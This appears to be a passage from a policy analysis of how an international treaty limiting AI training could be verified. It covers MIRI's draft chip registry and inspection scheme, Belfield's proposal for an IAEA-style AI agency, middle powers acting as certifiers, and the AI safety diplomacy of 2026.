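Supplier states could still check China's figures. ASML knows how many machines it has sold to Chinese factories, and its engineers see many of them running. Japanese firms know how much photoresist those factories buy, which gives a rough upper limit on the number of wafers they can print. Any estimate of AI chip production would be loose, because the same machines also print chips for phones. It would be less reliable still if the MATCH Act's export controls drove foreign engineers out of Chinese factories, since Washington would lose some of its best information about what the factories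 produce.

### Finding chips already sold

Barnett expects tracking new production to be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Under MIRI's draft, each member would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared sites and hand over a register with locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

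MIRI estimates how soon authorities could register clusters of different sizes. The table lists those estimates alongside the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

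There is almost no margin in this schedule. The date for the smallest clusters also falls well after the draft's own 120-day deadline.

Large sites are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the substations and waste heat. A cluster of a few hundred could sit in an ordinary commercial building, so finding it would depend on sales records, customs files, police work and informants. Taiwanese server makers would have to disclose where they had shipped their machines, and Singapore and Malaysia would have to trace the ones that passed through. Megaspeed's law firm is now counting the company's processors, and a treaty would require a similar count from every owner, which inspectors would check.

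Such records already miss many chips that have been diverted. MIRI thinks smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A cluster of 10,000 of these chips could pass the training limit in little more than a day.

Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming and refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove it was hiding nothing. The UAE poses a smaller version of this problem because its armed forces can buy American AI chips without a licence. The underground buildings it is considering as protection from Iranian missiles would also be harder to monitor from above.

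### Inspecting data centres and checking workloads

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to determine what they are being used for. Most of the chips are in the United States and China, but the agreement would also need host states such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia to admit inspectors at short notice. MIRI suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach any site from an airport with international flights within 12 hours.

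As drafted, the agreement would have the council approve short-notice "challenge" inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites or an ally's. MIRI responds that both countries would also keep using their own intelligence agencies, but that doesn't help smaller members without comparable agencies.

Inside a data centre, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and watch the traffic between chips. They could also slow that traffic, which would let a company keep running an existing model but prevent it from training a large new one.

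A more direct check is to make the operator log every job and then rerun some of them to see whether the results match. Suppose that 2 percent of the jobs in a log are false. The chance that a random sample of *n* jobs includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98^*n*

If 2 percent of the jobs in a data center's log were false, inspectors who reran 100 jobs at random would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one false job, and rerunning 200 would raise that to 98 percent. Inspectors could therefore catch a careless cheat with little work. But the check covers only chips that appear in the log, and rerunning a job requires the customer's code and data. A bank that rents an American company's servers in Abu Dhabi would not want Chinese inspectors to have either.

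Locks built into the chips could reduce the need for on-site inspectors. MIRI cites an estimate that locks able to withstand a government's attempts to defeat them would take two to five years to develop. Until then, if inspectors couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm they were off.

The draft is weakest on AI systems that do AI research. MIRI concentrated on training because, it wrote in 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That assumption looks less safe now. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned after a briefing from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. Checking what trained models are doing would mean monitoring far smaller clusters, because a trained model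 needs only a few processors to run.

### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies continue training frontier models under national rules, while an International AI Agency harmonises those rules and checks that governments enforce them. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. It would grow out of the national AI institutes, starting with joint tests of models and working up to trial inspections of data centres.

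A separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would give the agency some enforcement power, because a state whose rules were not certified could not import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it. Belfield notes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The goods on the main nuclear export list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers.

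| | MIRI's draft | Belfield's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Banned | Allowed if regulated |
| Founders | United States and China | National AI institutes, mainly of the United States and its allies |
| Who judges compliance | A council of two, with a technical body | An agency with many members |
| Penalty for staying out | No chips or chipmaking tools, and possibly force | No advanced chips |

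Belfield's plan could be better for Saudi Arabia or Malaysia than the present system. Published standards would replace private bargaining with the White House, and a government that met them could expect to receive its chips. The plan resembles the AI Diffusion Rule but adds inspectors.

China is the difficulty for Belfield's chip agreement. The agreement builds on existing American export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back, and an import ban threatens China less as its own chip output grows. Belfield also expects the proposed institutions to take years or decades to build, which is poorly suited to a technology developing as quickly as AI.

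### Could a middle power certify compliance?

Tran argues that rivals who can't check each other's AI need an intermediary. Even developers can't fully explain how a frontier model reaches its answers, so reading its code verifies little. Tran compares this to how regulators approve drugs based on trials, without knowing exactly how the drugs work. If trust depends on audits, certificates and disclosure, the countries that run those procedures gain influence. Tran thinks "technological swing states" are well placed to run them because they deal with both sides.

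Tran presents three cases. South Korea has kept its options open by delaying commitments, and a national AI law has strengthened its standing in international forums. Singapore cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on separate tasks. Industry groups have used its 2019 model framework for AI governance as a template, and it tries to make OECD, ISO and Southeast Asian rules compatible. India tries to shape the terms of the debate. It used its 2023 G20 presidency to move discussion from security towards development, and Tran finds that this language carried over into later negotiations.

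No country in these cases certified anything for both Washington and Beijing. South Korea's delays won temporary waivers, Singapore's framework is voluntary, and India changed an agenda. Tran doesn't claim a complete causal theory and allows that the three governments may not have planned their influence. The cases show that a middle power can shape rules and gain time, but not that it can referee between two rivals.

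Trust is also a problem because all three countries belong to Pax Silica. Singapore has the best claim to neutrality because it has also joined China's AI organisation, but BIS has just named it a diversion risk.

Few middle powers have institutions suited to certifying compliance. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. The evaluation bodies' lack of enforcement power matters less here, because a certifier needs access and technical skill, and the superpowers would punish violations.

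Tran's argument fits some agreements better than others. If governments agreed that models must behave safely, nobody could confirm compliance by inspection, and much would depend on who ran the tests. Verifying a limit on training mostly means counting chips and operations, which the superpowers could do themselves if they had access. In that case, a third country would be more useful for protecting their secrets. Singapore, for instance, could host the computers on which inspectors rerun a sample of workloads, so that neither superpower saw the other's code.

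MIRI mentions a more drastic version, in which the superpowers would move important AI infrastructure into third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if a party withdrew. The UAE has offered the most land and power of any host, but it has committed to American technology, so Beijing would be unlikely to put its chips there. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres would also make any government hesitate to volunteer.

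### The diplomacy of 2026

The agreements governments discussed in 2026 were much more modest. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies and four non-governmental organisations, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

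The Netherlands is the only supplier state that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which commits it to the view that no state or company can manage the risks alone. None of the reported promises concerns chips, so the declaration does not require ASML to change anything.

Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No country has to respond to this request. Chan and Alden of LSE IDEAS, a think tank at the London School of Economics, see a risk that new bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI will be hollow. They also warn that rival regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards.

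Britain has the most ambitious plan. In September, Burnham pitched the country as an honest broker for a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposal the Manchester Compact and said he aimed to secure agreement on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

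Inspectors could confirm that a company had reported an incident or admitted an outside expert, but they could not yet confirm compliance with the guardrail about control. The institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort also needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20 but neither signed the Paris Call, which gives the G20 an advantage as a forum.

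The national AI institutes have worked together since 2024 in a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It compares methods for testing models but can't oblige its members to do anything. The table uses Belfield's 2024 list of members, which does not include China.

| State | Paris Call | Network of AI institutes | G20 member |
|---|---|---|---|
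| Netherlands | Signed | Through the EU | Through the EU |
| Germany, Japan, South Korea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Yes |
| UAE, Malaysia, Taiwan | No | No | No |

Taiwan, whose participation matters most for verification, is in none of these forums. The UAE and Malaysia are also missing, although inspectors would need access to their data centres and customs records.

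Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) urges governments to prepare treaty texts and agreed red lines that they could adopt quickly in a crisis. MIRI's *Summary* likewise says an alarming crisis or near miss might prompt rapid action. But a treaty text would be of limited use if nobody had tried the inspections. South Korea and Taiwan could try one now by matching a month of memory shipments against the processors that TSMC packaged with them. The companies already have the records. They would want someone neutral to do the matching, because the figures would show SK hynix how much Samsung sells and to whom.
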